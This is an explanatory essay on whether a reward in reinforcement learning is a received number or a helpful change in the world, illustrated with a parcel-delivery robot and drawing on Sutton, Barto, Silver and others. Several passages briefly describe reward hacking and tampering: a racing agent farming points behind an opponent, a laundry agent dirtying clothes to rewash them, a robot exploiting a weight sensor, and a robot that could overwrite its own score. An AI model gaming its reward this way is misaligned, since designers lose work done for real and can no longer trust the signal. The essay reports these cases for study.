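# What counts as an external reward for an agent: a received signal or a helpful change in the world

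## Agents, goals and two definitions of reward

Reward has two common meanings. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, it usually means a number that the program receives at each step. Psychologists, and nearly everyone in ordinary conversation, also use the word for objects and events, such as food at the end of a maze, an opened door or a finished job. The choice between these meanings usually makes no difference, because people who build learning systems arrange for the number to arrive when something good happens. It matters when the number or the useful event occurs without the other.

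A robot has to deliver a parcel to a room behind a locked door, and it has no key. Its learning software receives one point when the parcel is on the shelf inside and zero at all other times. While the robot stands in the corridor, a gust of wind forces the door open. The robot rolls in and puts the parcel on the shelf.

An engineer reading the log would probably say the robot got one reward, since the log shows a single point, at the shelf. A bystander in the corridor might well count the open door as a second reward, because it was exactly what the robot needed. Neither has a fact wrong, and they could agree on every event and number in the episode and still count the rewards differently.

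### The parts of the problem

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything the agent deals with. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the decision-making part, so even its body belongs to the environment. On that reading, the agent is the robot's control program, and the wheels and gripper are part of the environment, along with the door and the wind. "The robot" is shorthand for the program.

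A *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including where the robot is, whether the door is open, and where the parcel lies. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a camera image. If the camera points at the floor, the door can open without changing the observation. An *action* is what the agent sends out, such as a command to roll forward or push the handle. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, for example "wait while the door is shut, and go through when it opens".

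The *reward signal* is the number that the learning process receives as a score for the latest step. In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), every message from the environment to the agent pairs an observation with a separate reward. Their toy example uses (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). The parcel robot would receive (door shut, 0), then (door open, 0), and finally (parcel on shelf, 1). The gust changes the observation but not the reward.

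The *return* is the sum of the reward signals over time, often with later ones counted less. If later signals count fully, a run that ends in a delivery has a return of 1, and a run that ends in the corridor has a return of 0. *Value* is the return the agent can expect from a given state onward, under a given policy. The state with the door open has a higher value than the state with the door shut because a delivery is more likely from there, although neither state gives a reward itself.

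Here a *goal* is a ranking of outcomes. For example, the people who built the robot rank a parcel on the shelf above a parcel in the corridor. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives a version that accounts for chance. It defines an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. A goal then specifies, for any two probability distributions over experiences, which one the agent prefers or whether it is indifferent. The probabilities matter because the wind can open or shut the door, so the robot can only make a delivery more or less likely.

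Amir and colleagues place the ranking inside the agent. A machine's designers also have a ranking, which may differ from the machine's. Reinforcement learning adds another source of confusion. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in the field use "goal" both for maximising the return and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. Legg and Hutter deliberately use both senses. In the narrow sense, their agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. In the broad sense, its goal is whatever the environment rewards, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. For the parcel robot, the narrow goal is to collect points and the broad goal is to deliver parcels. Delivery is certainly the designers' goal, but whether the robot has any goal of its own depends on how it works inside, which we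 can't learn from the log of points.

A point also doesn't mean much by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" gets its meaning from the preferences it stands for, which in their case are preferences over ways of behaving. If a delivery earned the robot 50 points instead of 1 and everything else still earned zero, the numbers would stand for the same preference.

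### The two definitions

With this vocabulary the engineer's answer and the bystander's answer turn into definitions.

Under the *signal definition*, the reward at a step is the number that the agent's learning process receives as the score for that step, and nothing else is a reward, however useful it may be.

Under the outcome definition, a reward for an agent is any change in its environment that helps achieve the agent's goal, whether or not the agent receives a signal about the change.

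A reward is a number under one definition and a change in the world under the other, so the table compares them by whether the agent got a reward at each step. Strictly, under the signal definition, the robot receives a reward at every step, and that reward is nearly always zero. The table follows ordinary speech and counts the robot as having got a reward only when the number is above zero. It also assumes that the robot has the same goal as its designers, which is delivery.

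| What happens | Reward signal | Reward under the signal definition? | Reward under the outcome definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits at the locked door | 0 | No | No |
| The wind blows the door open | 0 | No | Yes |
| The parcel reaches the shelf | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions agree at the shelf because the point and the delivery come at the same time. In such cases it is easy to treat the signal and the thing gained as the same, as in a game that Legg and Hutter describe. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Formally, the reward is a signal worth $1. It is also the two coins, and the player has no reason to ask which is "really" the reward.

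The two definitions differ in the case of the door. A defender of the signal definition can agree that the gust helped the delivery, but would say that the robot moved to a state of higher value without receiving a reward. Both sides can describe everything that happened, so part of their disagreement is about what to call a "reward". Using two terms would settle that part: "reward signal" for the number, and "rewarding event" for an object or event that people also call a reward.

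Sentences that use "reward" without saying which definition is meant are still ambiguous, though. "The robot learned to get more reward" means that it learned to get more points under the signal definition, but that it learned to make more helpful changes under the outcome definition. A robot could get better at one while getting worse at the other. This could happen if a faulty shelf sensor sent a point while the parcel was still in the gripper, because the point would be a reward under the signal definition but wouldn't help the delivery.

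Even writers who treat reward as a number sometimes describe it in words that seem to cover the open door. These words explain what the number is for, and the designer may still decide that it should register only the final result. Legg and Hutter introduce the reward as a signal of how good the agent's current situation is, and Silver and colleagues call it a measurement of "progress towards a goal". A robot facing an open door is in a better situation than one facing a locked door, and it has surely made progress. But Legg and Hutter add that they have not specified what causes high or low reward. Silver and colleagues describe the signal for AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, as zero until the final step and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so a brilliant move halfway through the game earns no reward when it is played.

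The outcome definition also has loose words, "goal" and "helps". Whether an event is a reward depends on the agent's goal, so the same gust is a setback for a guard robot whose job is to keep the room shut. "Helps" can cover a wide range of events. Abel and Ho use the example of someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon, and who therefore trains, eats well and turns up at the starting line. Under the outcome definition, mild weather in the training months is a reward for that runner, and so is a train that runs on time on the morning of the race. Few people would call these rewards in conversation. Applying the definition to hard cases requires an account of what counts as helping and how to measure it.

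The *reward hypothesis*, a well-known conjecture due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a received signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. Even if those conditions hold for the parcel robot, we still have to choose between the two definitions to decide whether the door counts as a reward. The hypothesis concerns whether some signal exists whose total tracks the goal, and one point on delivery is such a signal. It doesn't determine which events along the way should be called rewards.

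### What a definition of reward is for

People want a definition of reward for at least four purposes: to specify a learning problem, to explain why a behaviour grew stronger, to predict what an agent will pursue, or to say what is good for the agent. A definition can serve one purpose well and another badly, and much of the disagreement about the word arises because people have different purposes in mind.

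Writers on psychology and the brain already distinguish several of these meanings of reward. Schultz's encyclopedia entry *Reward* (2015) distinguishes its functions in learning, in approach and choice, and in emotion, and sets aside the everyday sense of a bonus for good performance. Macmillan's textbook section *Reward Mechanisms of the Brain* separates what we like, what we want, and what reinforces behaviour. Neither list includes the use of reward to specify a learning problem, which is an engineer's concern.

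The signal definition is the obvious choice for that job. Silver and colleagues specify a problem as an environment with a reward signal and a total to maximise, such as the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step. A programmer can run a problem specified this way. A learning algorithm can't use "whatever helps the delivery" until somebody has written down the goal and a way to score help.

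The outcome definition is still useful for checking the reward signal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts treat the signal as identical to the *reward function*, the rule that assigns the numbers, while in others it carries only limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true" reward function, which defines the designers' real goals. Judging a signal to be distorted requires an independent idea of what counts as success.

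Both definitions have a harder time explaining why behaviour grew stronger. If the robot's camera points at the floor when the gust comes, the open door helps the delivery just as much, but the robot can't learn from it at that moment, so helpfulness alone doesn't explain learning. The encyclopedia article *Reinforcement* similarly distinguishes "reinforcement", which now mostly refers to behaviour that becomes more frequent because of its consequences, from "reward", which one can speak of delivering without any evidence that it affected behaviour.

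But the reward signal is also often only part of the explanation. Many learning rules adjust the policy according to the reward signal plus the change in estimated value. Suppose the robot has learned that open doors lead to deliveries, and it is nudging the handle when the wind blows the door open. It may become more likely to nudge handles, even though the reward signal was zero. Explaining this requires the value estimates and the learning rule as well.

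After a robot has trained on points for a long time, the points predict its behavior fairly well. If the shelf sensor responds to weight, the robot may learn to put anything heavy on the shelf, and an observer who knew only the designers' goal would not predict this. Still, an agent's own ranking of outcomes can differ from the one its reward signal implies. Amir and colleagues warn of this problem in experiments, where nothing guarantees that the subjects' preferences match the reward signal in the task design.

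The outcome definition avoids the mismatch if it uses the agent's own goal. But observers usually infer that goal from what the agent pursues, which makes the prediction nearly circular. The prediction becomes informative when observers infer the goal in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. Abel and Ho stress that goals combine with new knowledge, so a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching matters. Similarly, if the robot's goal really is delivery, it should head for an open window once it learns that the window leads to the same room.

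Neither definition shows what is good for the agent. The parcel benefits the person who ordered it, and it is not clear that a point benefits anything. People can also achieve goals that leave them worse off. Even in the biological case, something can be a reward without feeling good. In a longer review from the same year, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz describes rewards by their effects, as objects that induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. The rewards in Schultz's encyclopedia entry mostly meet a bodily or reproductive need and bring pleasure, with a few exceptions, including maternal care. Getting up repeatedly at night for a crying baby neither meets a bodily need of the parent's nor brings pleasure.

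## Reward as a number the agent receives

Textbooks on reinforcement learning use the signal definition. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard introduction to the field, treats the subject as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal, and the agent receives one such number at each time step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses the term this way. It states that "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent" and describes the signal as an immediate measure of performance. In both books a reward is a quantity, so a physical outcome, such as a parcel on a shelf, is not a reward.

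### One cycle of the loop

At step 40, say, the parcel robot's software has a camera image of the shelf, with the parcel still in the gripper. Its policy picks the action "open the gripper" and sends that command to the motors. The parcel drops onto the shelf, where a weight sensor registers it, and code turns the reading into a score of 1. At step 41 the software receives a new camera image and the number 1. The learning process uses the number to make "open the gripper" more likely in situations like the one at step 40, and the policy chooses its next action based on the new image.

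In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) calls the part that computes the score the *critic*. A critic only scores what the learner did, unlike a "teacher" in machine learning, which tells the learner what it should have done. The critic belongs to the agent's environment even if it runs on a robot's own computer, because the agent can't change the scores at will.

An agent needs some way of knowing its goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) rule out two options before choosing a numerical reward. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language. So they add a channel with the simplest meaning they can think of, a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies every observation and rates the current situation.

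Their agent and environment take turns, starting with the environment. A history therefore runs o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on, where o is an observation, r a reward and a an action. The first reward comes before the agent has done anything, so a reward in this sense doesn't have to result from the agent's actions. For example, if the engineers had connected the critic to the door as well as the shelf, the robot would have received a point from the gust of wind.

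Silver and colleagues treat a squirrel's brain as an agent that receives sensations from the squirrel's body and sends motor commands back. The reward is something like satiation, which they describe as negative hunger. Eating a nut raises satiation. Burying a nut for the winter brings no reward that day because satiation doesn't change, but it still has value because it leads to a meal months later.

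Even this example mixes the two meanings of reward. The paper's drawing of the squirrel uses an acorn as the symbol for reward, and the caption describes the squirrel as maximising its consumption of food. Eating and relief from hunger usually coincide, but a squirrel that filled its stomach with something indigestible might relieve its hunger without eating any food.

The squirrel example is meant to support the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which says that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding place. Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation fails to explain many of these abilities, including knowledge, perception and language. This dispute is about how much a reward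 signal can explain, and it doesn't settle whether the signal is the right thing to call a reward.

### Where the number comes from

The robot's number comes from a sensor and the squirrel's from its body. The signal definition covers both because it doesn't specify what produces the number or what, if anything, the number represents. According to Barto, a well-posed problem needs only a function that assigns a number within fixed limits to each state, or to each combination of state, action and next state. The function could track deliveries, body temperature or the price of tin.

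Barto calls this level of abstraction "a distinct advantage". It let researchers develop the theory without first agreeing on how reward signals arise in brains or how they ought to arise in machines. They could then apply the same methods to very different systems, each with its own assumptions about the source of the signal. Barto also acknowledges that the theory leaves out much of what psychologists study as motivation, as well as how a single number relates to an agent's preferences.

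Legg and Hutter similarly concede that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its state as good or bad for a particular agent. In humans that interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot. The most accurate framework would therefore consist of an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets the environment and issues the reward. Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment because that is simpler for their purposes.

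*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces the goal system to the engineer in artificial intelligence and ultimately to evolution in animals. In one family of biological theories, reward derives from the body's need to keep its essential variables within the limits it can survive, so the number at least represents something that matters to the organism.

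Robots have no such inheritance. Kory Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in *The Reward Problem* (2024) that most research presumes a meaningful reward signal at every moment, in any environment where an agent might find itself. That assumption is safe in an environment the researchers programmed themselves. But "we do not program the world", and a robot in a real corridor receives no reward until somebody installs a sensor and writes a critic.

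Even in games, defining the reward number takes work. The reward in Go depends only on who wins, but rule sets give different results in rare cases, so the developers had to choose one that a computer could score. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's team combined many signals from the game and weighted them partly by their own opinion of what mattered. An agent rewarded only for winning and penalised only for losing trained about ten times more slowly. Sony's team first rewarded its racing-game agent for progress around the track. The agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent, where it could collect points without risking a collision, so the team had to add a reward for overtaking.

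Mathewson concludes that rewards come from humans, and that the field has mixed up two problems. The "RL Problem" is how to maximise a given signal. The "Reward Problem" is where the signal comes from, who designs it, and how. Some colleagues replied that any signal is good enough for studying algorithms. Mathewson answers that success on signals the experimenters designed is poor evidence that an algorithm works on every signal.

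Barto and Mathewson are both right, since Barto is defending a theory and Mathewson is worried about using it. Someone who wants a robot to work in an office can't take the number for granted the way a mathematician can. Mathewson's complaint also matters for the signal definition itself, which implies that if an environment has no critic and the agent has no other source of scores, nothing in that environment is a reward, however well things go for the agent.

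Rewards now come from more sources. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts them into rewards that humans provide and rewards that other AI models generate. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience. According to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, such agents should design their own reward functions, which would match users' preferences with signals from the real world. People would then no longer have to write the critic by hand, but the preferences would still come from them.

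### The reward hypothesis and the word "received"

Almost anything can produce the signal, and Sutton's reward hypothesis is that the signal can express any goal. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the wording to Sutton and Michael Littman: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the cumulative sum is the return. Its expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a policy that delivers the parcel on seven runs out of ten has an expected return of 0.7.

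Sutton's hypothesis is that some reward signal can represent a given goal, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that an agent will develop abilities by pursuing a given reward signal.

Opinions of Sutton's hypothesis vary. Amir and colleagues treat it as central to current theory, while Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar signal is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the conditions we put on preferences, but its use of the word "received" bears directly on what a reward is.

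*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. In the first, called *subjective goals*, the number is already in the agent's observation, or the agent can compute it from the observation. In the second, called *objective goals*, an outside observer supplies the number as an extra input. "Objective" here means that the preferences belong to someone other than the agent, usually its designer, not that they are impartial. That person may also see things that the agent can't.

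A heating controller that learns when to run a boiler can illustrate both readings. On the first reading, its rewards could follow the temperature example in Legg and Hutter's 2006 report, where cold and roasting both come with 0.0, warm with 1.0 and hot with 0.3. Because each temperature always has the same number, a controller that stored this four-line table could look up its own reward whenever it read the thermometer, and nobody would need to send it anything.

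In the second case, the thermometer is in the hall, and a tenant in the bedroom enters a score every hour. The hall is equally warm at noon and midnight. At noon the tenant is comfortable and enters 1. At midnight the bedroom window is open, so the tenant is cold and enters 0. The controller has made the same observation twice but received different rewards. No table of hall temperatures could reproduce the scores, so the controller depends on the tenant for them.

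The reward an agent receives can also change with time alone. In the version that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adopts for designers, each reward already includes the discount for later steps. If the discount is 0.9 per step, the same hour of comfort gives a reward of 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

An ordinary wall thermostat gets no rewards on either reading. It switches the boiler at a fixed temperature and has no learning process to receive a score. It might still have a goal. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay, Matuschak reports Sutton's view that a system has a goal when seeing it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour.

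A dog is harder to classify. Suppose its owner gives it a biscuit each time it sits at the kerb. Legg and Hutter compare their reward channel to this kind of training, and the second reading seems to fit, since the owner has the preference, watches traffic that the dog ignores, and decides when to give the biscuit. But the dog receives the biscuit as a smell and a taste, not as a number. These are observations, and the dog's nervous system has to turn them into whatever changes its habits. Described this way, the dog fits the first reading, because its own body does the scoring. Barto similarly holds that the reward signal is more like the output of a brain's reward system than like an object in the animal's surroundings.

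If the dog has just had dinner, the owner may consider the biscuit a full reward while the dog's nervous system barely responds to it. Under the signal definition, the reward is that weak response, because it is what the learning process receives. The biscuit was an attempt to cause a stronger one. The tenant has more control over the reward than the dog's owner does, because the controller learns from the exact number the tenant types.

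### What the definition rules out

Suppose a technician repairs a leak in the boiler while the tenant is away. The controller can now do its job better, but nobody has noticed the repair or entered a score, so the controller has received no reward under the signal definition. If the tenant comes home to a warm bedroom and types 1, that 1 is the reward, and the repair is one of its causes. The repair wouldn't have been a reward even if the controller had noticed it, just as the parcel robot didn't get a point for seeing the open door.

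The definition also includes numbers that don't represent anything anyone wants. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect a great many, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or even build a corporation. They use the example to argue that maximizing almost any signal can require intelligence if the world is rich enough. Each point is a reward under the signal definition, although the pebbles may be of no use to the agent or anyone else. Points from a random number generator would also count, as long as the learning process used them as scores.

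The signal definition is odd as an account of what is good for an agent, but it is useful for finding faults. An engineer who uses it can say that a faulty shelf sensor gave the robot a reward by mistake, and then fix the sensor. Under the outcome definition, the engineer needs another word for the signal that taught the robot a bad habit.

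## What makes a reward external

The sensor that scores the parcel robot is easy to call external, because it is fixed to the shelf and not to the robot. Other cases are harder. A squirrel's satiation comes from its own body, yet the standard theory treats it as reaching the agent from outside. Writers on reward use "external" in at least five senses:

- The rewarding event lies outside the body. A biscuit does, and a pleasant memory doesn't.
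- Something other than the learner computes the number. "The learner" here means only the part of the animal or machine that learns from reward signals.
- Someone else chose the reward function, as the robot's engineers did.
- The agent does the activity for a separate consequence, as when a child tidies a room to get pocket money. Psychologists call this extrinsic motivation.
- The reward depends only on outward behaviour and its effects, so the agent's thoughts make no difference to it.

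The following cases show how much these senses differ. A hungry rat runs through a maze and eats the food at the end. A pupil finishes a page of sums, and the teacher praises the work. A program plays a video game and learns from the score.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Chentanez, Barto and Singh give a more exact example of the fourth case, curiosity. Their program explores a simulated playroom that contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. They built it to treat changes in light and sound as interesting. Each such change earns the program a reward proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it had given to that change. If the reward is exactly 1 − *p* and the program gave the light a 0.1 probability of coming on, the reward is 0.9 when it does. After some practice *p* might be 0.95, and the same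 light then brings only 0.05, so the program gets "bored" and turns to something else.

| Sense of "external" | Food for the rat | Praise for the pupil | Curiosity in the playroom | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event lies outside the body | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Something other than the learner computes the number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else chose the reward function | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
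| The activity serves a separate consequence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only behaviour and its effects matter | Mostly | No | No | Yes |

The game score is external in every sense, which may be why people who work mainly with games seldom need to separate the senses. Praise is harder to classify. The teacher decides when to give it but doesn't control how strongly the pupil's brain responds, and a pupil who believes that this teacher praises everybody will probably get less out of the same words. The rat's food is worth more when the rat is hungry, but hunger is a condition of the body, not a thought. The light in the playroom is outside the program, but it is surprising because of a prediction inside the program.

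The row on separate consequences is really about activities. The rat runs to get the food, but it may have no further purpose in eating it.

Whether something outside the learner computes the number depends on what we count as the learner. If we counted the whole rat, the answer for food would change to "no", because the rat's own brain computes it.

### The boundary rule

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually part of the environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The body presumably computes the rewards too, but they are still external to the agent.

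The parcel robot affects its reward when it puts the parcel on the shelf, but it can't change that reward arbitrarily. It can get the point only by doing something that the critic scores, not just by deciding to have it.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is the software that uses the battery level, high or low, to decide whether the robot should search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1, and the robot gets −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Although the battery is inside the robot, it is part of the environment because the agent can't set its charge at will. The −3 is therefore an external reward under the boundary rule.

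The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent can know a lot about what lies beyond it. The parcel robot could have a complete copy of the critic's code and still be unable to get past a locked door. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which people can fail to solve even when they know exactly how it works.

They put the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. If the robot could give itself a point at any time, it would have no reason to deliver anything. A well-posed problem requires this separation, but a real machine may not have it. If the robot's software can overwrite the memory cell that holds the score, the engineers' diagram is wrong for that robot.

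The boundary between agent and environment can also move. Someone who models driving could place it at the accelerator, brake and steering wheel, further out at the turning force on the tyres, further in at the driver's muscle twitches, or higher up at decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto hold that the choice depends on the purpose, and that one complicated robot may contain several agents. For example, a high-level agent might decide "go to room 12", and this decision would be part of the state of a lower-level agent that drives the wheels. If the high-level agent also scored the wheel driver on arrival, the score would be external to the wheel driver, even though the robot's own computer produced it.

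Some evaluations are made inside the agent. When the wind opens the door, the parcel robot's estimate of value rises, and the robot may learn to nudge handles as a result. Barto calls the part that makes such estimates an "adaptive" critic and places it in the agent, unlike the critic that computes the reward signal. The evaluation therefore comes from inside the agent, although the door is out in the corridor. The flat battery is an event inside the robot, but its score comes from outside the agent.

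### An environment inside the body

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for the environment. Chentanez and colleagues redrew it so that readers would not mistake the agent for a whole animal. They split the environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, which contains the critic. "The critic is in an animal's head", they write. The agent is a smaller box next to the critic, and they call the agent and the internal environment together the "organism".

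In the new diagram, the teacher's spoken praise reaches the pupil's ears as a sensation. The internal environment converts the sensation into a reward signal of some strength, so the agent doesn't receive the reward signal directly from the teacher. The internal environment also gives the agent information about the current state. The agent then decides what to do, perhaps to start the next page, and the internal environment turns the decision into hand movements.

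Barto uses the same diagram eight years later and concludes that all reward signals come from within the organism, though their triggers differ. A pat on the head is an external trigger. Drinking when thirsty combines an external object with a condition of the body, and recalling a memory may need nothing external. An agent's actions can also be internal, since releasing a hormone counts as one. Singh et al. (2010), who also studied how reward functions might evolve, draw the diagram the same way in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

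Barto would also change the vocabulary, calling the critic's number a "reward signal" and keeping "reward" for objects and events, as psychologists and neuroscientists do. He quotes Schultz's description of rewards as things "that make us come back for more". In the terms used here, Barto's rewards are rewarding events. Having two terms helps describe the dog's biscuit after dinner, where the rewarding event is unchanged but the signal is weak.

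This also answers an old complaint that reinforcement learning can only describe agents working for outside rewards, because the reward arrives through a separate channel. Barto replies that the channel begins at the edge of the learning component, which is inside the body, and that a critic inside the head can assign reward for novelty as easily as for food.

The diagram suits animals better than software. Barto relies on a common-sense idea of where an organism ends and admits that this may be hard to define. If engineers moved the parcel robot's critic from the robot to a server, and it kept sending the same numbers at the same moments, the robot would learn exactly the same things, but the redrawn diagram would now place the critic in the external environment instead of the internal one. For machines, whether a reward comes from inside or outside the "organism" can depend just on where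 the critic runs. Whether it comes from outside the agent matters more, because that depends on what the agent can control.

### Why "intrinsic" does not mean "internal"

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use "internal" and "external" to describe where a reward is produced, and "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe what kind of reward it is. They say that writers on robotics and reinforcement learning sometimes confuse the two distinctions, treating rewards from the outside part of the environment as extrinsic and rewards from the inside part as intrinsic.

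Homework illustrates the difference between external and extrinsic motivation. One child works hard because their parents will punish laziness, so the motivation is external and extrinsic. Another works hard because they believe it will lead to a dream job years later. Nobody is pushing this child, so the motivation is internal, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. A third child works hard simply because they enjoy the maths, so the motivation is internal and intrinsic.

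The child with the dream job shows why the two distinctions can't be the same. The example also shows that "internal" is ambiguous. Oudeyer and Kaplan call the motivation internal because the child's own conviction causes the effort. Someone who asked where the rewarding event lies would call the same case external, because the job is outside the child's body.

Motives can also mix within one activity, as when a child studies partly for the grade and partly out of interest. An extrinsically motivated activity can also serve one that is done for its own sake. For example, a child who dislikes cycling may cycle to the court because she loves tennis.

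The definition of intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its own sake" can become circular. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead build on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's observation that exploration depends above all on properties such as novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity, which all involve comparing pieces of information. They define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons, regardless of what the information means. A robot that seeks surprising readings from any of its sensors meets this definition. A robot that tries to keep its battery charged has an internal motivation but not an intrinsic one, because its reward function has to treat one particular reading as a measure of energy.

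This makes the distinction precise enough to program, but a poorer fit with human curiosity. A blog post, *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, points out that the night sky is one of the most predictable sights, yet people have studied it for thousands of years. It adds Rosa Cao's example of a stone that gives off a steady stream of blood. The stream would be predictable after a day or two, but a scientist might spend a lifetime trying to explain it. The post criticizes models of curiosity based on surprise or prediction error, and Berlyne's list is wider. Still, the scientist is puzzled because the blood comes from a stone, and a definition that ignores meaning seems to miss this.

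Barto doubts that any sharp line exists. He places rewards on a continuum according to how directly they have served survival and reproduction, with eating near one end and play near the other. He agrees with Oudeyer and Kaplan that rewards can't be classified by location, because outside objects often trigger curiosity and the state of the body affects how rewarding an outside object is. He thinks the psychologists' definition is good enough for most purposes.

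Classifying rewards by their provider gives different results again. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines external rewards as those that come from outside the subject, from scientists, companies or the environment. They are often physical, like the treats in experiments on animal intelligence. Internal rewards come from within the subject and are typically biological, such as the release of dopamine.

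Chen wants to compare the intelligence of people and machines, and the definition helps show why offering both the same reward can make a test unfair. In a puzzle game, a program will probably aim only for the score, which is an external reward. A person may give up some points to have more fun, and the score will then underestimate that person's intelligence.

It has two difficulties as a general definition. First, a rat that eats a treat gets both an external reward from the scientist and an internal one from its own brain, so we have to say which one we mean. Second, Chen describes a laundry agent "designed to earn high internal rewards by cleaning dirty clothes", which might dirty clean clothes to wash them again. Somebody else evidently chose this agent's rewards, so if they are still internal, "provided by" has to refer to whoever or whatever delivers the reward, not whoever chose the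 reward function.

Chen's wording includes "the environment itself", which covers the wind that provides the parcel robot with a way in. The wording doesn't require the robot to receive a number, so a supporter of the outcome definition could call the open door an external reward.

### Does the reward function belong to the agent?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to the standard diagram. He argues that the world only changes state, as when a door opens or a parcel lands on a shelf, and that no number comes with the change until the agent interprets it as good or bad. He concludes that the reward function, which does the interpreting, belongs to the agent and not to the environment.

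*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* takes up the argument from Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii and supports it with an analogy to vision. A brain receives only electrical impulses from other cells and has to infer from them what is in the world. Photons exist in the world, but the brain constructs colour. The post argues that an agent similarly has to infer its rewards from the changes it observes.

The premise that the world only changes state is hard to dispute for animals, and Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets it. The premise looks weaker for the heating controller whose tenant types in a score every hour, since a number does arrive from outside. Goldberg could answer that a key press is also a change of state, and that the controller's software still has to treat it as a score.

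The analogy with colour shows only that an agent must infer what its reward function takes as input, not where the function itself comes from. When the parcel robot decides from a camera image that the parcel is on the shelf, it makes an inference that can be wrong. Assigning a reward of 1 to that situation is a separate step. The rule that a parcel on the shelf is worth a point isn't a guess about the world, and the robot couldn't discover it by looking at shelves.

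The argument also depends on the premise that whatever interprets the change is part of the agent. This contradicts the boundary rule. Sutton and Barto agree that the interpreting probably happens inside the body, but they put it outside the agent because the agent can't alter it at will. Even if they and Goldberg agree on every fact about the animal's brain, who is right about where the reward function is depends on what "the agent" means. Goldberg is right if it means the whole animal, and Sutton and Barto are right if it means the learning component.

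Goldberg's point is about whose reward function it is, and the boundary rule is about whether its owner can change it, so both can be right about the same person. For example, most people who hate the taste of coriander can't decide to like it. The dislike is theirs in the ordinary sense, since nobody else supplies it, but they can't directly control it.

The blog post claims that rewards wholly intrinsic to the agent would break a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that reward comes from the environment. Under the boundary rule, such rewards need not break it. The playroom program computes surprise within itself but outside the component that chooses its actions, so the reward still comes from the environment in the required sense.

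Goldberg concedes that the algorithms stay the same wherever we put the reward function, since the learning process gets the same numbers in the same order and makes the same adjustments. But Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary can matter for steps that process the input before learning. For example, if a program shrinks each camera image before the learner uses it, two scenes may look identical once shrunk. They then share one value if we count the shrinking as part of the environment, but may have different values if we count it as part of the agent. As a result, the same analysis can give different performance guarantees for the same problem. Jiang deals with this by analysing a standard algorithm in a way that doesn't depend on the boundary. Goldberg's concession probably stands, because Jiang's cases concern what the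 agent observes, and relabelling the reward function doesn't change the observations.

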